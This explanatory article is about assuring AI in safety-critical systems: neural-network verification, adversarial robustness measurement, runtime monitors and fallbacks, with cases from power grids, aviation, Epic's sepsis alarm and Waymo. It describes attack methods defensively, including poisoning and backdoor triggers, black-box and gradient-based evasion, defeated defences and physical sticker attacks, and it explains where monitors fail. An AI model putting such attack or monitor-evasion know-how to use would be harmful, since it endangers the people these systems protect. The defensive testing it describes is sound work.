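- ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, 77 more than the winner. It may simply be better at them. But the benchmark contains hardly any properties that are false, so a tool that wrongly answered "proved" every time would look just as good, and ACT gave ten faulty answers elsewhere.

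Two of the benchmarks address this by including tasks with known answers or hidden counterexamples. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a developer can at least require two verifiers to agree, preferably two that do not share code or methods. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it in two months. But it borrows some of the winner's techniques, so agreement between those two would be weaker evidence.

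### Exact arithmetic and real hardware

Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds after every step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds the 1 before subtracting, and 1 if it subtracts first. Two chips that add a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore get slightly different scores, and near a decision boundary they may give different advice.

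The verifiers also round numbers. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in theirs because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. They monitored the accumulated rounding error and corrected it when it exceeded one in a million, but acknowledged that this does not guarantee a correct result.

Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that missed the limits by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be counted as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample overturns a proof only if it meets the limits with no tolerance when the organisers run the network on a fixed software version. This makes the result reproducible, but the network may behave differently on the aircraft, which will run other software on another chip.

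A margin between the proven bound and the safety limit helps more. In the small example, y stays at or below 0.5 and the limit is 0.6, so rounding would have to shift the output by 0.1 to matter. A proof with no margin needs a verifier that accounts for rounding, as PyRAT's developers say theirs does on ordinary processors. The proof also needs evidence that the deployed hardware calculates the same way.

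### A proof covers only what somebody specified

The most serious objection to formal verification is that a proof applies only to the property the engineer wrote, which may be much narrower than it sounds.

Property 3 of ACAS Xu requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The formal version covers only aircraft that are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and each flying at 960 feet per second or more. At the same altitude, they would meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move the aircraft about 20 feet sideways, and it needs to move 500. The 42 proofs are correct, but they do not show that the system warns anyone in time. An engineer could specify a larger region, but that makes the proof harder. Reluplex could not settle property 7, which covers nearly the whole range of inputs.

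Perception is harder to prove safe because nobody can write a formula for which combinations of pixel values show a person on a railway track, as an engineer can for "less than 500 feet apart". Researchers use substitute requirements, each of which covers much less than the real one.

The most common property is local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same when each pixel of a given image changes by up to a small amount. One image classifier in the competition is right on 83.5% of its test images, and for 66.0% of them a verifier could prove that it stays right under every change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. Resistance to actual attacks is measured separately. Each proof covers only small changes to one image that someone has already labelled, so it doesn't guarantee a correct answer on the next image the camera takes.

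Other specifications describe how the image is produced. In one benchmark the camera moves or turns, and the winner proved 93 of 100 properties. But the movements are around a hundredth of a millimetre, less than any camera on a moving train would experience. Another benchmark puts an image generator in front of the network, so that a property can refer to the distance of the car in the picture instead of to pixels. The winner settled 20 of 21 such tasks, 12 of them by finding counterexamples. Such a proof covers every image the generator can draw from the stated inputs but no others, so it doesn't cover fog if the generator never learned to draw it.

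Testing needs a specification, as formal verification does, because somebody has to recognise a failure. But a verifier needs a general rule, while a person can judge test images one by one without stating one.

Many critical systems, however, do not work on images. Power grids, for example, follow known physical laws. The competition's power-flow properties limit how far a network's proposed operating point may violate four constraints, such as the maximum flow on a line. The winner settled 68 of the 69 power-flow tasks. For a real grid, the operator would still have to set the limits. The benchmark's designers chose their limits partly so that a simple attack would not find a violation too easily, and they concede that the benchmark's changes in load do not exactly match physical laws.

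Partial specifications are also useful. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part. Nobody can state the right estimate for every combination of sensor readings, but engineers can require the estimate to move in only one direction as certain readings change. Doctors could require that a fall in blood pressure from normal to very low, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the sepsis alarm's risk score. An alarm could meet this requirement and still miss most cases of sepsis, but a counterexample would prove that the alarm has a fault and show which readings trigger it.

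Specifying the whole system is sometimes easier than specifying the network. Bak and Tran only had to state that the aircraft must not come within 500 feet of each other, rather than which advisory is right in each situation. However, the proof then depends on a model of everything around the network, including the aircraft, the sensors and the other pilot. Where no one can write such a model, engineers may still be able to verify a simple fallback controller and rely on testing for the network itself.

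## How is resistance to attack measured?

A proof of robustness covers every change within its limits, whether a fault or an attacker causes it. If a component is too complex to verify, developers have to attack it themselves and measure the damage. Random trials cannot replace these attacks, because an attacker deliberately searches for the rare inputs on which the component fails.

### The threat model

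The result of such a test applies only to the kind of attacker the testers imitated. A threat model describes this attacker's goal, what they know about the system, what they can change and by how much. Suppose a developer reports that the grid assistant withstood 95% of attacks. If the testers could change only one reading by 1%, that result is no evidence about an intruder who can change every reading by 10%, or about a supplier who tampered with the weights before delivery.

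*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current classification of these attacks, groups attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data and the network's design. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Few real attackers know everything, but a white-box test shows the worst case.

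Keeping a network's internals secret also gives only limited protection. An attacker can train a substitute network, find inputs that mislead it, and often use the same inputs against the original. Attackers who can query the original typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to mislead it with recent black-box methods. A black-box threat model should therefore state how many queries the attacker can make.

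### One measure for each kind of attack

An evasion attack alters the inputs to a finished model, while a poisoning attack corrupts its training. A privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model. A supply-chain attack enters through a third-party component, such as a data set, pre-trained model or software library.

| Attack | Possible measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
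| Evasion | Adversarial accuracy: share of test inputs that the model still gets right under attack | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Poisoning | Success rate of an attack after the developers poison a stated share of their own training data | Whether somebody has already poisoned the real data |
| Privacy | Share of training records that an attacker identifies at a fixed rate of false accusations | Other leaks, such as theft of the model |
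| Supply chain | Share of outside components whose origin and contents the developer has verified | A dishonest supplier |

For n test inputs xᵢ with correct answers yᵢ, and changes of at most ε, adversarial accuracy is

A(ε) = (1/n) × number of inputs i for which f(x) = yᵢ for every x within ε of xᵢ.

Testers cannot try every possible attack, so they run a selection and count the inputs on which all of them fail. This count is an upper limit on the number of inputs that resist every attack, because a better attack could still succeed on some of them. Counting only the inputs for which a proof rules out any successful attack gives a lower limit.

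Some poisoning lowers a model's accuracy overall, and an ordinary test reveals it. A backdoor is harder to find, because the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a small patch in an image. Developers can measure their exposure by training a copy of the model on deliberately poisoned data and counting how often the trigger produces the answer the attacker wants.

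Systems that keep learning are especially exposed to attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors of cyberattacks on industrial plants, which operators often retrain on recent data because the plant's signals drift. An attacker can imitate a corrupted sensor during retraining, so that the detector later accepts the real attack as normal. A useful measure of such a detector's resistance would be the number of days of falsified data the attacker needs.

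The privacy measure fixes the rate of false accusations because an overall average can hide a serious leak. Suppose an attacker wants to know whose records trained the sepsis alarm, and tests 1,000 patients who are in the data and 1,000 who are not. The attacker names 51 patients as being in the data and is right about 50 of them. Across all 2,000 patients, though, the attacker is right about only 1,049, or 52%, which is hardly better than guessing.

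Differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise during training, limits this risk. In its basic form, the share of members an attacker correctly identifies is at most e^ε times the share of non-members mistaken for members, where ε is now the privacy setting. With ε = 1, an attacker who mistakes 0.1% of non-members for members can identify at most 0.27% of members. Developers often choose a much larger ε, which requires less noise, because noise reduces accuracy. The 2020 US census used 19.61. The formula gives no useful limit at that value, so simulated attacks are still necessary.

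Vassilev and colleagues give no ready measure for supply-chain attacks, and the one in the table is a stopgap. A matching checksum shows that nobody altered a file after it was published, but the published file may already have contained a backdoor. Inspecting the weights may not reveal the backdoor either, since researchers have described backdoors that are undetectable in theory, although it is unclear whether they are practical.

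### An attack on a simulated power grid

Most research on evasion concerns images, where each input has a correct answer. A grid agent makes thousands of decisions in a row, and one bad decision may do no harm if the next one corrects it. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, therefore measured how a whole run develops under attack. Their work is part of AI4REALNET, the EU project with the 62 indicators.

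Tjhay and colleagues took a ready-made agent that relieves congestion on a simulated 14-node power grid. Each step represents five minutes, and a run lasts at most 8,064 steps, or four weeks. The attacker can falsify the agent's readings of generation, load and line flows, but can't alter the grid itself, the agent's weights or its switching commands. They justify these limits by assuming that the model and the switching equipment are better protected than the measurements.

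Three disturbance agents falsified the readings:

- **Random faults.** In each step, with a probability between 20% and 100%, a new fault affects one reading. It sets the reading to zero in a fifth of cases and otherwise multiplies it by a random factor. A fault lasts six steps on average.
- **Gradient-based attack.** In every step, the attacker estimates how the agent's preference for its best action would respond to a small change in each reading. It then shifts the readings by up to 10% to make that action less attractive.
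- **Trained attack.** An attacker trained by trial and error chooses when to strike and how. It can steer the agent towards a particular action with changes of up to 10%, or set up to three readings to zero or a very large number.

The 10% limit comes from earlier research, which reported that the calculations control rooms use to check their measurements miss changes up to that size. Neither attacker needs to know the agent's weights, but estimating the gradient requires the agent's score for an action, which an intruder may not be able to see.

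The main measures compare a disturbed run with an undisturbed one. The reward Rₖ is the simulator's score for how well the grid is running in step k, and aₖ is the agent's decision in that step. A prime marks values from the disturbed run, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lost reward | Total reward without disturbance minus total reward with it | Σ Rₖ − Σ R′ₖ |
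| Changed decisions | Number of steps in which the disturbance changes the decision | Σ 1[a′ₖ ≠ aₖ] |
| Steps survived | Number of steps in which the grid's state s is in the set S of permitted states | Σ 1[s′ₖ ∈ S] |
| Reward per action | Total reward divided by the number of steps in which the agent does something | Σ R′ₖ / Σ 1[a′ₖ ≠ "do nothing"] |
| Time to fall | From the start of the disturbance to the lowest reward | h_min − h_start |
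| Time to recover | From the lowest reward to the highest one after it | h_max − h_min |

They also measured the area between the two reward curves, which reflects both how far the reward fell and for how long. They compared how similar the grid's state was in the two runs, and scored each changed decision from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembled the original.

### What the attacks did

All results are averages over 35 runs. Total reward and steps survived stayed above 90% of normal under the gradient-based attack and under random faults, except at the heaviest fault level, which added a new fault in every step. Under the trained attack, total reward, steps survived and reward per action all fell below 30% of normal. For an agent that would otherwise have kept the grid running for the full four weeks, that means a blackout in less than nine days.

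| | Random faults, 20% of steps | Random faults, every step | Gradient-based attack | Trained attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed decisions per 1,000 steps | 6.1 | 33.7 | 1.7 | 53.4 |
| Similarity of changed decisions to the original | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.240 | 0.025 |
| Steps until reward reached its low | 479 | 431 | 476 | 424 |
| Steps until reward recovered | 527 | 405 | 467 | 518 |
| Steps until the grid's state recovered | 331 | 304 | 452 | 1,057 |
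| Area between reward curves per 1,000 steps | 47 | 78 | 10 | 109 |

The trained attacker changed only about 5% of decisions, roughly 1.6 times as many as the heaviest random faults, but the consequences were far worse. The number of changed decisions is therefore a poor measure of harm, since a few changes at the wrong moment can matter more than many harmless ones. The gradient-based attack, which ran at every step, changed fewer than two decisions in 1,000, and the replacements were closer to the originals.

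Reward per action is also easy to misread. It fell under random faults because the agent acted more often for a similar total reward. Under the gradient-based attack it rose above 120% of normal, which Tjhay and colleagues take as a sign of resilience. But the ratio can also rise because an attack makes the agent act less often. If total reward was no higher than normal, the agent must have acted at least a sixth less often. Acting less often did little harm here, but on another grid the agent might have skipped important actions.

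The recovery times are the least convincing part of the results. Reward took 518 steps to recover under the attack that ruined the agent's performance, and 527 under the mildest random faults. One likely reason is that a run ends when the grid blacks out, so the worst falls in reward have no recovery to measure. The area between the curves was also larger for random faults at the 40% level (146) than for the trained attack (109), and it rose and fell as the faults became more frequent. The time the grid's state took to return to normal distinguishes the attacks better. Under the trained attack, it was 1,057 steps, or more than three and a half days.

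Tjhay and colleagues conclude that their method finds weaknesses that random or gradient-based disturbances miss, and that such agents can recover up to a point if they solve the congestion. The first conclusion is well supported. A developer who had tested this agent only with moderate random faults would have seen it keep over 90% of its reward and had no reason to expect a collapse.

They also looked for weak spots by calculating, for each reading, how often the decision changed when the gradient-based attack strongly altered it. The rate was especially high for line flows and the load at one substation. An operator could use these rates to decide which meters to protect first.

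It is uncertain how well these results apply to a real control room. The study tested only one agent, on a grid of 14 nodes. The agent acted alone, whereas a dispatcher might have rejected some of its choices. A control room might also filter out readings of zero or of impossible size, and the results do not separate these crude changes from the subtle ones. An attacker limited to 10% might have done much less damage. Tjhay and colleagues set no pass marks and leave it to future work to agree on thresholds with the people who would use such an agent.

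### Why measured robustness is often too high

A defence looks strong if it is tested only against weak attacks, and its inventors have little incentive to spend months trying to break it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a long history of defences that seemed to work until somebody designed an attack for them. Carlini and Wagner got past 10 methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 published defences.

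Many of these defences failed because they blocked only the usual attacks, which follow the gradient, a measure of how the output changes when each input value changes slightly. The defences made the gradient zero or random but did not remove the inputs that mislead the network. An attacker who knew about the defence could still find those inputs by approximating the gradient or searching without it.

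The problem persists with newer designs such as spiking neural networks, whose units exchange short pulses. To attack these networks, attackers have to replace the true gradient with a smooth substitute. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) found that a better substitute made attacks much more successful, and that earlier tests had significantly overestimated the networks' robustness.

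*RobustBench* is a public benchmark that runs the same set of strong attacks, called AutoAttack, on every defence. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who created it, exclude defences that mainly obstruct the gradient, such as those that add randomness, and invite others to submit attacks that lower a defence's score. An early edition, from about the end of 2020, lists four published defences, two of them from leading conferences, with an adversarial accuracy between 0% and 1.35%.

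The main table concerns CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. An ordinary network classifies 94.78% of the unaltered images correctly, but 0.00% under attack. The best network gets 93.68% right unaltered and 73.71% under attack. The best result under attack in the early edition was 65.87%, so defences have improved, but an attacker can still mislead the best network on about a fifth of all images. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the best result under attack is 59.68%, with changes limited to half the size allowed on CIFAR-10. The newest entries in these tables date from 2024.

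Almost all the leading networks use adversarial training, in which developers add misleading inputs, labelled with the correct answers, to the training data. This prepares a network for one threat model but can make it less accurate under other conditions. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while the three adversarially trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of disturbance, but the developer of a railway camera would also need to know how the network performs in fog.

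The choice of attack can matter even among respectable methods. One defence scored 58% in its inventors' tests but 53.42% against AutoAttack. Testing on more images would not have revealed this gap, because chance accounts for an error of only about one percentage point with 10,000 images, and a weak attack overstates resistance however many images are used.

A credible adversarial accuracy figure comes with the threat model, a list of the attacks and evidence that at least one of them was designed for this particular defence, preferably by someone motivated to break it. Testers can also check the attack by increasing how much it may change the input. If adversarial accuracy does not fall to zero when the limit is removed, the attack is faulty, because an attacker with no limit could replace an image of a cat with one of a dog.

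### From the model to the system

Adversarial accuracy measures how often a model is still correct once an attacker controls the input. The security of the whole system also depends on how hard it is to gain that control and on what stops a bad output. Real attackers often use simpler methods than gradient-based attacks. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 manipulated pages among them, and the attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping and blurring.

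An attacker who targets the sensors may not need access to a computer. Researchers have caused a classifier to mislabel a road sign by putting black and white stickers on it. A test that slightly alters every pixel in an image file can miss such attacks, because a sticker changes only a few pixels but changes them a lot. The sticker also has to work from different distances and in different light. Testers should therefore put physical objects in front of the real camera and count the failures.

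The main network security question for the grid assistant is whether control room staff can tell genuine readings from forged ones. Testers can send forged readings from inside the company network and record what share the system accepts and how long it takes somebody to notice. If the system rejects nearly all of them, a model with mediocre adversarial accuracy may be acceptable. Relying on a robust model when the system accepts forged readings is riskier, because even the best models in the benchmark fail on many inputs once an attacker can alter them.

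An attacker can reach the model itself through its suppliers or update channels. An attacker who can install new weights doesn't need to make subtle changes to the readings, and measurements of the old weights no longer apply. A system test can include unauthorised updates and count how many the system installs. Tjhay and colleagues left out attacks on the model partly because they expected it to be restored quickly, so the test can also measure how long the operator takes to restore a clean copy.

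An authorised update can also weaken security. Developers often store weights with fewer digits to fit a model on a small device, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that the added rounding error makes such models easier to attack. The tests should therefore use the exact version that will run in the substation or the aircraft. Tests of AI agents built on language models also have to cover instructions hidden in the text that the agent reads.

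Safeguards around the model, such as a load-flow check, help only if they still work when forged readings mislead the agent. Testers can check this by attacking the complete system, including its safeguards and a human dispatcher, and counting the harmful actions carried out rather than those the agent suggests.

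## How can a system in use detect that it can no longer be relied on?

Even an attack on the complete system tests it only under conditions that the testers chose, and conditions can change once the system is in service. A runtime monitor checks the AI component while it runs and can raise an alarm or hand over to a fallback. The monitor looks for signs that the component's answer is likely to be wrong. It rarely has access to the right answer, because a monitor that could work that out would make the component unnecessary.

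### What a monitor can check

The simplest monitor compares current conditions with the ODD. For the grid assistant, these conditions include the total load, the age of the readings and the number of outages. Engineers can write the rules for such checks by hand and verify them. For aircraft, *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* by Torens and Gupta lists altitude, light, weather and a permitted flight area as possible parameters. It notes that certification guidance requires supervision of these conditions during operation.

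An ODD monitor can only check conditions for which it has data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The network's ODD required clear daylight, but the data contained no weather information, so the ODD monitor checked only the aircraft's position and attitude.

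Other monitors compare each input with the training data. The grid assistant's ODD allows up to 70% wind and solar power, but the training data might contain hardly any hours above 60%. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. A basic monitor for images records properties such as brightness across the training set and flags any new image with an extreme value. However, a network can handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on inputs that closely resemble its training data.

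A monitor can also examine the component itself, including its internal values, its stated confidence and the consistency of its successive outputs. If the grid assistant suggests opening a breaker and a minute later suggests closing it, at least one suggestion is suspect. Stated confidence is the easiest of these signs to use, but it helps only if it is reliable.

### Calibration error

When a component reports a probability of 90%, it should be right in about 90% of such cases. Calibration error measures how far it is from this ideal. An assessor sorts n past outputs into groups with similar stated probabilities and compares the average stated probability cᵢ in each group with the observed frequency oᵢ:

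calibration error = Σ (nᵢ / n) × |oᵢ − cᵢ|,

where nᵢ is the number of outputs in group i.

Suppose the sepsis alarm gives 900 patients a risk of 2%, and 18 of them (2%) develop sepsis. It gives another 100 patients a risk of 60%, but only 20 of them develop it. The gap between predicted and actual risk is 0 in the first group and 0.40 in the second, so the calibration error is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04. This error looks small even though the alarm overstates the risk threefold for the patients whose scores would alert the nurses.

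*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this problem in a real alarm. It evaluates version 2 of the sepsis model from Epic, a maker of electronic health records, at the US hospital group Mass General Brigham. The calibration error was 0.05 under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, but only 2.9% of the hospital visits involved sepsis. A model that gave every patient a risk of 2.9% would have a calibration error of zero but would be useless. Dutta and colleagues call the Epic model's calibration relatively poor and note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

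### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a component's past errors, rather than its stated confidence, to put a margin around each new output. For example, when a neural network predicts the current on a line after a switching action, the operator might accept a 10% chance that the true current lies outside the margin.

1. Collect 99 cases that nobody used for training and for which the true current is known.
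2. Give each case a score for how wrong the network was, here the difference between predicted and true current in amperes.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Say it is 12 amperes.
4. Report each new prediction as a range, from 12 amperes below the predicted value to 12 above.

For N cases and an accepted error rate ε, the position of the threshold in the sorted list is

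k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that gives 100 × 0.9 = 90. The guarantee is that the true current will be inside the range with a probability of at least 90%. The reason is simple. The new case and the 99 old ones make 100 scores, and if the new score is equally likely to have any rank among them, it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. This holds for any network, however bad, though a bad one gets a wide range. If the top of the range exceeds the line's limit, the monitor can block the action.

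The argument requires exchangeable data, meaning every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. This assumption fails when conditions change. If the 99 cases come from spring and a heatwave then doubles the network's errors, the range stays at 12 amperes, the guarantee no longer holds, and the method gives no warning.

The 90% is also an average, even when the data are exchangeable. If one request in ten comes during an outage, the range could be right 99% of the time in normal operation and 9% of the time during outages, and the average would still be 90%. A developer can calibrate separately for outages if there are enough outage cases. With only 99 cases, the true rate for any one threshold could also easily fall anywhere between about 83% and 95% by chance.

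Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, applied the method to warnings for test pilots, who fly hard manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is only partly known. A flight counted as unsafe once sideways acceleration reached half the acceleration of gravity, and the monitor had to warn the pilot a quarter of a second before that. They calibrated the monitor on 50 simulated flights that became unsafe and tested it on 500 others, repeating this with ten calibration sets. The share of unsafe flights without a timely warning stayed below the chosen limit.

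The guarantee covers only missed warnings, so a monitor that sounded constantly would also meet it. Feldman and colleagues therefore also measured how often safe flights stayed free of alarms, and their monitor did well. But a quarter of a second is barely enough time for a person to react, let alone abort a manoeuvre. The simulation drew the aircraft's properties from a known range, and a real aircraft outside that range would violate the exchangeability assumption.

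### Why most alarms can be false

Take a monitor that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, in a system where one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are unfamiliar and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms are right, or about 2%. In general, with s as the share of unfamiliar inputs caught, f as the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged and b as the share of all inputs that are unfamiliar,

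share of alarms that are right = sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

Even if the monitor caught every unfamiliar input (s = 100%), only about 2% of its alarms would be right. People who get 49 false alarms for every real one are likely to stop responding. For half the alarms to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one familiar input in 1,050, instead of one in 20.

A common way to reduce false alarms is to require two flagged inputs in a row. If the errors were independent, the false alarm rate would fall to 0.05² = 0.25%, and about 27% of alarms would be right. They rarely are, because the shadow that triggers a false alarm in one camera image is still there in the next.

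The rate of alarms can be more informative than any single alarm. Over 1,000 independent inputs, the monitor above would normally raise about 51 alarms, usually between 37 and 65. If the share of unfamiliar inputs rose to 10%, the monitor would raise about 140. An operator could then be fairly sure that conditions had drifted, even without knowing which alarms were right.

Some drift does not show up in the inputs. If a hospital starts giving antibiotics earlier, patients with the same vital signs develop sepsis less often, and only a comparison of the alarm's scores with later diagnoses can reveal this. Dutta and colleagues compared the two for each week from March to August 2024 and detected no drift, though less than six months is a short time to look for it.

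### A runway detector with monitors

In their landing experiment, Dario and colleagues combined an ODD monitor, a monitor for unfamiliar images and a third that compared the network's internal values with those recorded during correct detections. They used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

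| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Correct but rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network's behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors rejected 40.8% of all images and caught almost half of the wrong ones. The wrong images they caught made up 9.7% of all images, and rejecting as many images at random would have caught 8.2%. Of the images that passed all three monitors, 17.7% were still wrong. Dario and colleagues see the monitors as complementary because their gains nearly add up, but the gains from random rejection would nearly add up too.

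The monitor of the network's behaviour was the most selective, since the network had answered wrongly on 38% of the images this monitor rejected. For the other two monitors the figure was 21% or 22%, hardly above the 20.2% for all images. This comparison slightly undervalues the ODD monitor, whose purpose is to stop the use of the network outside its ODD even when the answer is right.

The order reversed on deliberately degraded images. Under the heaviest random noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The monitor for unfamiliar images rejected all of them, while the behaviour monitor caught only about one wrong image in 17. The unfamiliar-image monitor, which measured brightness, saturation, the amount of edges and the variation in pixel values, also missed some kinds of degradation. A medium "frosted" blur nearly doubled the network's error rate to 38.6%, but the monitor rejected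 about as many images as it had without the blur.

Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use. A system could do without some images from a camera that takes many per second if the rejections were scattered. But in fog, when the pilot most needs help, the rejections would probably come one after another.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

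An alarm is useful only if it triggers a safe response. In runtime assurance, a simple, verified controller takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists its parts as a high-performance learned controller, a runtime monitor, a verified safe controller and a mechanism for switching between the two controllers. *GURU* (2026) cites uses in aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

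The monitor in a Simplex system usually watches the state of the whole system instead of the network. It hands control to the simple controller when the system nears the edge of its safe envelope, the set of states from which that controller can still prevent harm. A drone that flies at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor and the switch take half a second, the drone covers another 10 metres, so the handover has to begin at least 50 metres from an obstacle. Lengthening the delay to two seconds to reduce false alarms raises this distance to 80 metres, which makes the safe envelope smaller.

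Nobody has to prove anything about the network with this design, because the network can give any output without causing a collision as long as the monitor, the switch and the simple controller work. But the monitor needs a reliable position. If the position comes from a network that looks for the runway in camera images, an error in that network gives the monitor a wrong position too. Conventional sensors such as satellite navigation can provide a separate check in that case, but many camera tasks have no conventional alternative.

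The fallback must also be different enough from the component it replaces. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern with digital control systems is a software fault shared by all identical copies, and the established defence is to use different designs. For the grid assistant, the fallback is the dispatcher working by hand, which works for one assistant on a quiet day but perhaps not if a storm triggers the monitors in every control room in the region at once.

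### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have several years of experience with an alarm that performed worse in use than its developer's figures suggested. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, scored every patient's risk every 15 minutes. Evaluations usually report its AUROC, the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

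*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts for 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those patients had sepsis. It missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis, or 67% of all cases. It also added little to what doctors were already catching, identifying only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

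Much of the gap comes from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before any tests or treatment for sepsis.

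Version 2, released in 2022, is a different type of model that each hospital group can train on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, with thresholds set to catch 60% of cases.

| Evaluation | Version | AUROC | Cases caught | Alerts that were right |
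|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic | 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | – | – |
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 1 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 60% | 7% to 14% |
| Epic | 2 | 0.83 to 0.86 | – | – |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 2 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 2 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

Version 2 is clearly better, and this time the developer's figures proved accurate. Most alerts are still false because sepsis is rare. In Michigan, 4.1% of the visits analyzed involved sepsis, and the model wrongly flagged 17% of the others. The formula for false alarms then shows that only 13% of alerts are correct, which matches what the researchers measured.

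The 60% figure also needs correcting because the evaluation, on Epic's advice, excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. The model's early scores are unreliable for these patients. They made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the share the model caught there from 60% to 42%. The score needed to catch 60% also ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients or get far more false alarms.

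The COVID-19 pandemic also suddenly changed the mix of patients the model was used on. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts of version 1 because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that the model may have become less accurate with the new mix of patients, but that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff and beds are short. A rise in alerts therefore shows that something has changed, but not whether the model has become less accurate or the patients are sicker.

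None of these measures shows whether the alarm saves lives. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggests it might, and they consider that study prone to bias. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out hundreds of traffic lights, as described in eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

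The cars recognised the situation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from staff that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

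The monitor worked, but the fallback ran out of capacity. The figures in this example are invented, as Waymo has not published its own. Suppose ten staff each answer one request per minute and 100 requests normally arrive per hour, so nearly every car gets an answer at once. If a power cut raises the number to 1,200 per hour, 20 requests arrive each minute and staff answer only ten. After 15 minutes, 150 cars are waiting, and the last in the queue will wait another 15 minutes. Response times measured on an ordinary day would not have revealed this problem.

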